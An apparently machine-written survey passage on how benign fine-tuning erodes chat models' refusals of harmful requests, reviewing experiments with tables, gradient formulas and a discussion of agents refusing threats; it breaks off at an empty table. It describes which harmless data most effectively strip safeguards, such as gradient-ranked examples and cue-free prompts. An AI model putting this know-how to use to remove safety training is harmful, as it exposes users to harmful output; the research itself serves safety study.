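# Loss of refusals under harmless fine-tuning, and what it implies for dispositions that training rarely exercises

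## Refusals, fine-tuning and behaviour that later training does not touch

Chat models such as ChatGPT or Meta's Llama normally refuse requests for things like working malware or help with a fraud. Developers build in this behaviour deliberately, but it is easy to damage by accident. After benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusing, a chat model often starts to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.

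In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable chat model of moderate size, on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave the model the same set of harmful requests before and after this training and had a second language model judge the replies. The share judged unsafe rose from 6 to 75 per cent.

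This could easily go unnoticed. In an early study of the effect, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) imagine a firm that fine-tunes a chat model as a tutor for high-school students, trusting the model's existing safeguards and adding none of its own. The tutor may explain algebra very well and still produce harmful material unrelated to its lessons. The firm would have had no reason to ask for such material while building the tutor.

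Models have many tendencies that everyday training data rarely involve, and refusing is the one researchers have measured most. Whether harmless fine-tuning puts the others at similar risk depends on why it weakens refusals, and explaining that requires some account of how training works.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. The model learns grammar, facts and programming in the process and, as Guo and colleagues point out, also forms internal representations of harmful material. The pretrained model can continue text, but it has no settled habit of following or refusing instructions.

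Those habits come from post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat model. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers, and use human ratings to make preferred replies more likely. Llama-2-7b-Chat, one of the two models that Qi and colleagues tested, acquired its safeguards from example instructions and then from repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on human feedback about safety.

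The simplest of these techniques, and the one at the centre of the refusal experiments, is supervised fine-tuning. It needs a set of prompts x₁, x₂, … and for each prompt xᵢ an answer aᵢ that the model ought to give. Training then looks for weights θ that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An answer that already has a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

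Safety training includes harmful requests paired with refusals, so a model lowers its loss by refusing. Benign fine-tuning data has no such pairs, so the loss no longer depends on how the model responds to harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them can have the same loss as one that refuses none.

Fine-tuning of this sort is routine. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers fine-tune their models or had announced plans to. Developers also keep training their own models, and improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises that year's International AI Safety Report. A behaviour learned in one stage of training therefore has to survive the later stages.

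### Why training on one prompt changes the answer to another

A neural network uses the same weights to reply to an algebra exercise and to a request for malware, so a training step that improves the first reply will usually change the second by some amount. In a lookup table with one row per prompt, by contrast, new rows could be added without changing the old ones.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give a formula for that amount. Let u be a training example (a prompt with its target answer) and let o be any other prompt with a reply of interest, say a harmful request with a refusal. One training step on u, with step size η, changes the log-probability of o by approximately

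Δ(o, u) ≈ η ⟨∇ log p(o), ∇ log p(u)⟩

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that shows how strongly and in which direction the log-probability changes as that weight increases. The angle brackets stand for the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the algebra answer and (−1, 1) for the refusal. Multiplying the gradients weight by weight gives −2 and 1, which sum to −1. With a step size of 0.1, one step on the algebra exercise therefore lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 0.1, which cuts its probability by about a tenth. If the refusal gradient were (1, 1), the same step would make refusing more likely, and if it were (1, −2), the step would have no effect on refusing. Real models have billions of weights, and there is no reason for the products to cancel exactly.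 The formula is an approximation for one small step, whereas a training run takes many steps and the gradients change as it proceeds.

The size of the effect depends on two factors in particular, which Ren and colleagues separate for the last layer of the network. The first is how similar the model's internal summaries of the two prompts are. These summaries tend to be somewhat alike even for unrelated prompts, so a difference in subject protects against the effect less than one might expect. The second is whether training on the two replies changes the probabilities of the same words in the same direction. Each training example raises the probability of the next word in its answer and lowers the probability of the alternatives.

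Ren and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example unrelated to safety. They trained models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with worked solutions, and looked at how the models then answered multiple-choice questions that call for a bare letter. Each worked solution makes openings such as "To solve this" slightly more likely and a bare letter slightly less likely, although no training example is a multiple-choice question. They call this slow accumulation erosion, to distinguish it from collision, in which a few strongly conflicting examples cause the damage. When the maths solutions came in a different format from the behaviour under test, the models still learned the maths and that behaviour largely survived. Training data can evidently disturb a behaviour through the format of the answers, whatever their subject.

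Fine-tuning on maths problems also weakens refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard fine-tuning on GSM8K made two chat models substantially less safe, even though it used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. The model uses the added weights in every reply, so maths answers and refusals share them too.

How quickly such shifts show up in behaviour depends on how settled the behaviour was. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive that a small shift in the model's word scores changes the probability q of an acceptable reply in proportion to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99. A firmly trained refusal should therefore hardly change at first, and give way only after many small shifts in the same direction have added up. It therefore matters whether harmless data consistently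 shift the scores in one direction.

### Dispositions, and what it means to exercise one rarely

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property that concerns what something would do. An object can have a disposition without ever showing it in its behaviour. A glass, for example, can stay fragile for a century and never break. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M were C to come about.

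A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and the model can have it even if that situation never arises. For refusal, the situation is a harmful request from the user and the act is declining. Measuring refusal therefore requires defining both what counts as a harmful request and what counts as declining. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as harmful, whereas Guo and colleagues had their judge model label each reply safe or unsafe. The resulting harmful-compliance rates (the share of harmful test requests that a model answers) are not interchangeable.

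A glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, yet many philosophers would say that it is still fragile and that the packing merely masks this. Something similar seems to happen in fine-tuned models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training suppressed refusal in audio models but left their detection of harm intact. Huang and colleagues found that models which had lost earlier safety training relearned it faster than they had learned it the first time. A model that detects harm and answers anyway no longer has the disposition to refuse in the sense that matters for safety, because users meet the model with its present weights. One could still say that the disposition survives underneath, and what survives affects how easily a developer can restore refusals.

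A disposition is rarely exercised if the situation that triggers it almost never occurs in the later training data. How often the situation arises when people use the model does not matter, because the weights stay fixed while it answers them. A popular chatbot receives harmful requests every day, but if its next training set consists of recipes and algebra, that training never exercises its disposition to refuse.

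Threat refusal, a less familiar example, is the disposition not to give a threatener what it demands, even when conceding would be less harmful in the single case. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant owner whom a fraudulent company presses to buy a listing in its online directory. If the owner does not pay, the company will spend money on spreading damaging rumours. An AI agent with threat refusal, acting for the owner, would decline even if the fee were smaller than the harm the rumours would do. The rough rationale is that threats are a poor investment against someone who never pays. Such extortion is presumably very scarce in the instruction sets, maths problems and code on which people fine-tune models, so threat refusal would also be a rarely exercised disposition.

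### From refusals to other dispositions

Benign fine-tuning weakens refusals even though the data contain no harmful requests and no refusals. The data also contain no threats, so the inference is that threat refusal, and other dispositions the data do not exercise, may weaken too.

This argument generalises from refusals to other behaviours, so it fails if refusals are a special case. They might be, because the data may have touched them indirectly. Every Alpaca example is a request followed by a reply that does what the request asks. Training on a hundred such examples repeatedly rewards doing what is asked, and that can extend to harmful requests. On this reading, the training put compliance pressure on the model, a push towards answering, which directly weakened refusals. Their decline would then be poor evidence about behaviour that training does not touch, even indirectly.

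In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data might weaken refusals through catastrophic forgetting, the long-known tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, or through a tension between being helpful and being harmless. The two explanations have much the same practical implications for refusals, but different ones for how a model responds to threats. Forgetting puts any neglected disposition at risk, while a conflict with helpfulness endangers only dispositions that conflict with doing as asked. Under the second explanation, a model's resistance to threats is therefore at risk only if giving in to an extortionist is, for the model, a form of doing as asked.

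Refusals might also be unusually fragile. Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples were enough to break a model's refusals. The same examples lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 13 percentage points in a model of the same family that they had trained on such questions. They trace the difference to a narrow step late in the network on which refusing depends. If other behaviours do not depend on such a step, the loss of refusals is a poor guide to how well they will survive fine-tuning. But the comparison is not quite fair, because ordinary instructions draw on factual knowledge and never on refusal. The science skill may have held up because the new training kept exercising it. A better test would compare refusals with another disposition that the fine-tuning data did not exercise.

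If neither objection holds, the remaining explanation is undirected drift, in which fine-tuning changes the weights and behaviour that training neither rewards nor punishes changes too, in no preferred direction. The inference from refusals to threats would then be most straightforward, though such drift could strengthen a disposition as easily as weaken it.

The evidence is direct for refusals but mostly inferred for responses to threats. Researchers have measured refusals before and after harmless training in open models from several developers and in OpenAI's commercial GPT-3.5 Turbo. No known experiment trains a model to refuse threats and then tracks whether it still does so after unrelated training. The closest is a study by Oesterheld and colleagues, who measured how often GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in to threats before and after fine-tuning. Their training data consisted of threats, so the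 results show that fine-tuning can shape a model's responses to threats, but not what happens when the data contain none. Models also differ before fine-tuning. In preliminary trials, some seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers had to extend the prompt to get more varied behaviour.

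## What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Qi and colleagues provided the first direct evidence of how harmless fine-tuning affects refusals. Later studies have reported results ranging from almost no loss of refusals to models that answer three in four harmful requests. The results differ partly because the training differs and partly because researchers use different methods to judge whether an answer is harmful.

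### The first measurements

Qi and colleagues built their own test of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories such as malware and fraud. They based the categories on the uses forbidden by Meta's and OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 graded the replies using the usage policy and a grading guide, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of replies that got the top grade, 5.

They fine-tuned two chat models on data that an ordinary customer might use. Besides Alpaca, they used Dolly, a similar collection of instructions with human-written answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images, with which they turned Llama-2-7b-Chat into a model that can process images. They trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. For Llama, they trained all the weights using the officially recommended settings.

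| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting rates differ slightly between data sets because each data set had its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Each prompt stayed the same before and after training, so it cannot account for the rise.

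The rate went up in all five cases, but the loss of refusals was partial. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca gave a fully harmful reply to fewer than a third of the requests. In the same study, training on openly harmful examples raised the rate by up to 90 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca run on Llama with a learning rate (the step size of section 1) two and a half times as large. They also cut the batch size, the number of examples the training program averages over before each change to the weights, from 128 to 64, 32 or 16. Larger steps and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. The researchers suspect that larger, less stable updates move the weights further from where safety training left them. More passes through the data did not reliably lead to more harmful answers. They guess that a model that has fitted its training data too closely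 becomes bad at answering anything, including harmful requests.

Refusals also fell more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories. This happened in both models and with every harmless data set, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The developers' safety training may have included fewer examples from these categories, or the pretraining text may have contained more of the relevant material. Qi and colleagues leave the cause open. If thin coverage in safety training is the cause, a disposition that developers train with only a few examples would be at greater risk than refusals in general.

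### A hundred examples

The rise from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, described at the start of section 1, took far less training. Guo and colleagues updated all the model's weights 25 times, making five passes through 100 Alpaca examples in batches of 20. They used the test set from the 2023 study, with GPT-4o mini as judge, and averaged two runs. Under the same treatment, Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent. Training on 100 Dolly examples had a similar effect, with final rates of 66.9 per cent for Llama and 73.6 per cent for Qwen.

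To test whether firmer refusal training would prevent this, Guo and colleagues made two more versions of each model, one trained on 256 extra safety examples and one on about 10,000. Each example paired a harmful request with an explicit refusal. All four versions scored zero on the test before the benign fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, the rates were as follows:

| Model | No extra safety training | 256 extra examples | 10,000 extra examples |
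|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |

The smaller amount of extra training left both models worse off than none. The larger amount improved Llama's score by 16 points and left Qwen's unchanged. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies instead of on single correct ones. The Llama model trained this way also started at zero and ended at 67 per cent.

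Results were similar on two other sets of test prompts for the Llama version trained with 10,000 extra examples. On StrongReject, the extra training raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not comply with from 45 to 90 per cent, and the benign fine-tuning lowered it to 47. On WildChat, which has its own safety score, the score rose from 16 to 64 and then fell to 27.

These results seem to conflict with the expectation from section 1 that a firmly trained refusal should hardly change at first. The updates may have been too large for a formula about small shifts to apply. The refusals may also have been less firmly trained than they looked. A model that favours refusing by a narrow margin on every test request gets the same perfect score as one that favours it overwhelmingly, so a developer can't tell from the score alone which one they have.

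### How much of this is general damage

Guo and colleagues checked whether refusals broke down because the models had become worse in general. They trained separate copies of the two models on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and on MUSE-News, which tests knowledge of news articles, and then fine-tuned those copies on the same 100 Alpaca examples. SciQ scores fell by about 13 points in Llama, as section 1 mentioned, and by 5 points in Qwen. On MUSE-News, which scores an answer by its overlap with a reference answer, Llama fell from 46.2 to 39.8 and Qwen from 39.4 to 37.9. These losses are far smaller than the loss of refusals, and the researchers conclude that general usefulness declines only mildly.

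For Llama that conclusion is too generous. MMLU is a widely used exam of four-option questions on many academic subjects, on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. The same experiments produced these scores:

| Model and measure | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful compliance | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
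| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful compliance | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |

After 5,000 examples, Llama answered MMLU questions barely better than chance. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also fell, from 82 to 70 and then to 55 per cent. A firm that did even basic testing would probably discard such a model. The collapse in refusals after 100 examples therefore happened in a model that training had already damaged in other ways, and it is a poor estimate of what a careful developer should expect.

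General damage still cannot be the whole explanation. After 100 examples, Llama had lost about 31 per cent of the part of its MMLU score above guessing, and Qwen only 9 per cent. Over the same training, the share of harmful requests to which Qwen gave no unsafe answer fell from 93 to 36 per cent, a loss of roughly three-fifths. Refusals also declined before most of the knowledge was lost. Between 100 and 5,000 examples, MMLU scores collapsed in Llama and fell steeply in Qwen, while harmful compliance edged down in both. That slight fall in compliance may reflect models that had become too poor to give a usable harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues had guessed about long training runs.

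### Studies that found much less

A month after that work appeared, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, reported that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. They mainly studied specially constructed data and used ordinary Alpaca examples as the control. They trained three small chat models on 1,000 of the Alpaca examples and had a Gemini model grade the replies from 1 to 5. On AdvBench, a list of 520 bluntly harmful requests, the average grade for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.01 before training and 1.13 after. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct it was 1.00 after training. On two other test sets, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the averages were between 1.1 and 1.7 across the three models.

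They also counted how many AdvBench replies contained no stock refusal phrase. By that measure, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 4 per cent of requests after a longer run on Alpaca, 3 per cent after 1,000 examples from GSM8K (the school maths problems of section 1), and 2 per cent after 1,000 examples from SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

Both 2026 studies fine-tuned the same Llama model on Alpaca, but refusals collapsed in one study and barely changed in the other. Almost all of their other settings differed.

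| | Qi and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Weights trained | All | All | Small added set (LoRA) |
| Training on Alpaca | One pass through the set | Five passes through 100 examples | 300 updates on 1,000 examples |
| Batch size | 128 | 20 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
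| Test requests | 330, from usage policies | The same collection | 520, from AdvBench |
| Measure | Replies graded 5 by GPT-4 | Replies GPT-4o mini calls unsafe | Average grade from Gemini |
| Before and after | 0.3% and 16.1% | 6.2% and 75.4% | 1.01 and 1.13 |

The choice of measure explains little of the gap. An average of 1.13 on a scale that starts at 1 means at most 13 per cent of the replies can have received a grade of 2 or higher. Even if all of those counted as unsafe, the rate would be far below 75 per cent.

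The choice of requests may matter more. AdvBench consists of blatantly harmful requests, whereas a test drawn from usage policies also covers topics such as political campaigning, where refusals were weak. In the newer study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had a higher average grade on SORRY-Bench, which includes borderline topics, than on AdvBench.

The main cause is most likely the choice of which weights to train. When Guo and colleagues switched to LoRA but kept the same model, 100 examples, requests and judge, the rate after training was 2.4 per cent. That change alone almost closes the gap. The learning rates in the table don't help identify the cause, because the same rate affects a small added set of weights differently from the full set.

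LoRA doesn't always preserve refusals, though. The losses in *RefusalGuard* mentioned in section 1 occurred under LoRA, and one of the two models was this same Llama. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also used LoRA in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, on a Llama model with one billion weights and a Mistral model with seven billion. They trained each on about 14,600 examples from Alpaca or Dolly and repeated every run five times. Compliance with the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench rose substantially for every combination of model and data.

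As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but trained the small Llama model on its own answers to them. Harmful compliance then stayed much closer to its starting level, and with the Dolly questions it fell at first. The loss of refusals therefore depends on training answers that differ from what the model would have written, rather than on the mechanics of fine-tuning. This fits the loss function in section 1, under which training changes little on answers that the model already gives a high probability.

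### What counts as a harmful answer

In all these experiments a program classifies replies as harmful or harmless, and it can be badly wrong, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four chat models of one to eight billion weights with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from several collections. When the training task had checkable answers, they reported results for the version of each model that did best on the task, since a practitioner would normally keep that version.

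Llama-3.1-8B changed little. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, flagged 5.1 per cent of its replies before training, 6.9 per cent after training on GSM8K and 3.6 per cent after training on a set of harder science questions. For Qwen3-4B, the flagged share fell from 27 per cent to 8.5 per cent after GSM8K, so harmless training can also make a model safer.

After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the models answered with a single letter even when someone asked for something dangerous, as the researchers found when they read the replies. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, which contributed to a rise in the flagged share from 27 to 49 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 7 to 36 per cent in Qwen3-8B. A reply of "B" to a request for malware gives no help in writing it, although it does show that the model has lost the ability to hold a conversation.

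This error is unlikely to explain the collapse after 100 Alpaca examples, because Alpaca trains models to reply in full sentences and the loss also appeared on StrongReject and WildChat. The figures after 5,000 examples deserve more caution, because that Llama model could still do little else.

Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains words such as "I'm sorry", so it misclassifies an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal and gibberish as compliance.

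Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Some benchmarks measure whether the model complied with the request, and others measure whether its reply could do harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same Alpaca-trained models both ways and found that compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe general information. In the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. Similarly, Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama model complied with more requests for hate speech after training, but its text was on average not much more toxic than before.

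The choice of test requests can reverse a finding. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on requests from BeaverTails. Results also vary with the random seed. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, two runs that differed only in their seed ended at 73 and 82 per cent.

The studies also disagree on what longer training does. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmful compliance rose or stayed level over five epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw it rise in the first epoch or two and then decline, and they have no explanation for the decline.

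A difference of a few points between two studies therefore means little. The large rises that Qi, Guo and their colleagues measured are well outside this range of error, and they appear across several judges and test sets. These results establish that harmless training can remove refusals, but not how many it typically removes.

### Models that take speech

The effect also occurs in models that take audio input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* tests three, each with a component that turns sound into internal representations and a language model that writes the reply. The researchers trained the language model on harmless spoken questions and left the sound component unchanged. They then gave each model AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice and used a classifier to judge the replies.

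The study's harmful-compliance rate of 87 per cent comes from training on examples that the researchers picked for their closeness to harmful content. Random samples are a better guide to ordinary fine-tuning, and the table gives the rates after training on samples of three sizes.

| Model | Before | A quarter of the data | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
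| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Eight of the nine rates rose after training, though one rose by less than a point. Kimi-Audio became slightly safer after training on half the data, but its rate jumped to 33 per cent with a larger sample, so the effect can be erratic. On a second set of requests, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni again became less safe at every sample size, while Kimi-Audio became less safe only at the largest.

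Whether harmless training examples are presented as audio or text can determine whether a model refuses more or less after fine-tuning. The researchers took a selected quarter of the questions and trained Audio Flamingo 3 on them once as recordings and once as transcripts. The recordings raised its harmful compliance from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent, while the transcripts lowered it to 2.1 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both formats raised the rate, to 9.4 per cent with recordings and 16.4 per cent with transcripts. Because the recordings and transcripts contained the same words, the subject matter of harmless data cannot by itself determine how refusals change.

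### Reinforcement learning and larger models

The training described so far was all supervised fine-tuning. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model makes its own attempts at a maths or programming problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this should be gentler on refusals. The training they analyse rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. They derive what the best possible model under that objective would do. If r is a type of reply to prompt x and p₀ is its probability in the starting model, its new probability is

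p*(r | x) = p₀(r | x) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z(x)

Here g(r) is the chance that a reply of this type earns the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A harmful request has no checkable solution, so no reply to it can earn a reward, and g(r) is 0 for both refusals and harmful answers. The factor exp(g(r)/β) is then 1 for both, and the probability of a refusal doesn't change. More generally, safety stays the same whenever the types of reply that succeed are no more or less safe than the others.

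The argument's weakness is that the formula treats every prompt separately, as the lookup table in section 1 would. A real network uses the same weights for many prompts, so training on maths can still disturb refusals, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training, using about 1,400 harmful requests and a classifier. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning.

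The first of those averages is less reassuring when broken down by model. The fall comes entirely from two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model without chat training. It already gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of the largest group of requests, so it had few refusals to lose. In the three other runs, which started from chat models, the share of harmful answers rose by roughly 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, counting each request equally, with the largest rise in the model with 32 billion weights.

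Even so, reinforcement learning did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Two supervised models gave 15 and 34 points more harmful answers than the 32-billion-weight chat model they both started from. Other groups had trained those two models on different data, which may explain part of the difference. The test also left out the models' usual chat format and told them to think step by step. Still, a rise of 4 points against 15 or more is good evidence that the training method matters. This result fits the control by Fraser and colleagues, because in reinforcement learning a model also learns from text it wrote itself.

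The 32-billion-weight models are also the largest open ones in any of these experiments, and their results show no sign that size protects refusals under supervised training. The evidence on commercial models is thin, covering only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, both several generations behind the current frontier. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on a smaller scale, but found it hard to compare with open models because OpenAI discloses so little about its fine-tuning process. Guo and colleagues, who worked with models of seven and eight billion weights, leave open whether refusals in the largest models are as fragile.

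## Harmless data that trains compliance

One explanation for lost refusals is compliance pressure, the push towards answering described in section 1. Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K cover different subjects, but nearly every example in them shows someone asking for something and getting it.

### How answering can displace refusing

The opening words of a reply largely decide whether it is a refusal. A model's refusal margin, m, is the score it gives at that point to refusing words such as "I'm sorry", minus the score it gives to complying words such as "Sure". If these were the only ways to begin, the probability of a refusal would be

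P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The model refuses 95 per cent of the time with a margin of 3 and half the time with a margin of 0.

Training on a harmless example raises the scores of the words that open its answer, relative to the alternatives. Some of this change carries over to other prompts through the shared weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a training run this lowers every prompt's margin (its log-odds of refusal) by 4. Nothing in the data pushes the margins back up, so a harmless request that started at −6 ends at −10, and the model answers it as before. A harmful request that started at 3 ends at −1, and the chance of a refusal drops from 95 to 27 per cent. Refusals could therefore collapse while replies to ordinary requests look the same.

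On this account, harmless data always push the model toward answering rather than refusing. Section 8 discusses whether the same pressure affects threat refusal.

Training on a harmless answer pushes against refusing more strongly when the model was more likely to refuse. At each position in the answer, a training step raises the score of the correct word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to that word's probability. If a model gives "I'm sorry" a probability of 0.001 on an algebra exercise, training on the exercise barely pushes against refusing. The push is 900 times as strong on a harmless question where the model gives those words a probability of 0.9.

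Ordinary examples can still narrow the margin by making openings that the model rarely used more likely. This fits the control by Fraser and colleagues described in section 2, in which a model trained on its own answers kept most of its refusals. Those answers also did what the user asked, but the model was already likely to produce them. Helpful examples therefore weaken refusals only if they replace a refusal or the model's usual way of answering.

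### When training replaces a refusal

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests, typically because the wording resembles that of a harmful one. Training a model to answer these harmless requests replaces refusals with answers. Wang and colleagues studied whether this change spreads to harmful requests. They found that it spread strongly only when the model initially refused many of the training prompts and those prompts shared no surface cue, a superficial feature that would let the model limit the change to them.

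The clearest comparison uses two harmless datasets with the same target answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 91 per cent of the prompts in the first and 94 per cent in the second. Only the second had a cue that the model could use to learn when to answer. After training on the first, the model complied with 69 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. After training on the second, it complied with 5 per cent. The model could fit the second dataset by learning to answer whenever the cue was present, and its other refusals survived. The lack of a cue mattered less when the model had fewer refusals to unlearn. After training on a dataset with no cue and an initial refusal rate of 33 per cent, it complied with only 11 per cent of harmful requests.

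The researchers trained with one random seed per condition. In the worst case reported in section 2, two seeds gave results 9 points apart, so a gap of 64 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Small differences between their other conditions could be due to chance.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues varied only how often the model refused at first. They prepared four sets of 100 harmless examples with identical answers and no obvious cue, and had a language model grade the trained models' replies to AdvBench from 1 to 5.

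| Training prompts refused at first | Average harmfulness grade after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

With the unaltered examples, the grade was 1.00. The more refusals the training replaced, the more harmful the model became, as compliance pressure predicts. The change did not show on ordinary requests. The same Llama model refused 3.0 per cent of held-out Alpaca instructions before training on the researchers' main dataset and 3.5 per cent after.

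Other learned behaviors can also depend on surface cues. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Half of its training prompts explicitly instructed it to do so. When every test prompt omitted the instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to give that reply in response to the instruction rather than the lack of an answer.

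Training a model to answer instead of refuse need not make it less safe if the same data also show it when to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) combined refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless prompts that share features typical of harmful ones. Models trained on this mixture refused fewer harmless requests and still became safer. When the harmless part came from Alpaca instead, a Llama-2 model started refusing many more harmless requests. Any push toward compliance from Alpaca was too weak, or came from prompts too unlike the relevant ones, to offset the refusals in the mixture.

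That result is relevant to how much of the damage from ordinary data comes from replacing refusals with answers. If a model initially refuses about 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, training on a hundred of them replaces only about three refusals. Consistent with this, ordinary Alpaca examples did little harm in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Their results are good evidence that learning to answer harmless requests can make a model answer harmful ones too, but replacing so few refusals can hardly explain the collapse Guo and colleagues observed after 100 random Alpaca examples. If compliance pressure caused that collapse, it must have come mainly from the way the answers were written.

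### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

An earlier line of work tried to predict which harmless examples do the most damage. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the product of gradients introduced in section 1. For a harmless example z with gradient g(z), they calculated

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩

where g_harm is the average gradient for a few harmful requests paired with harmful answers. A high value means that a training step on z should also make harmful answers more likely. A second version takes account of refusals:

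⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

Here g_safe is the average gradient for the same requests paired with safe replies. This difference estimates how much a step on z makes the harmful reply more likely relative to the safe one, similar to what a change in the refusal margin measures.

The researchers ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by each score and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 highest or the 100 lowest. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of replies to AdvBench prompts that GPT-3.5 graded 5 out of 5, averaged over five runs. The rate was zero before fine-tuning.

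| Data and score | 100 highest | 100 lowest | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|
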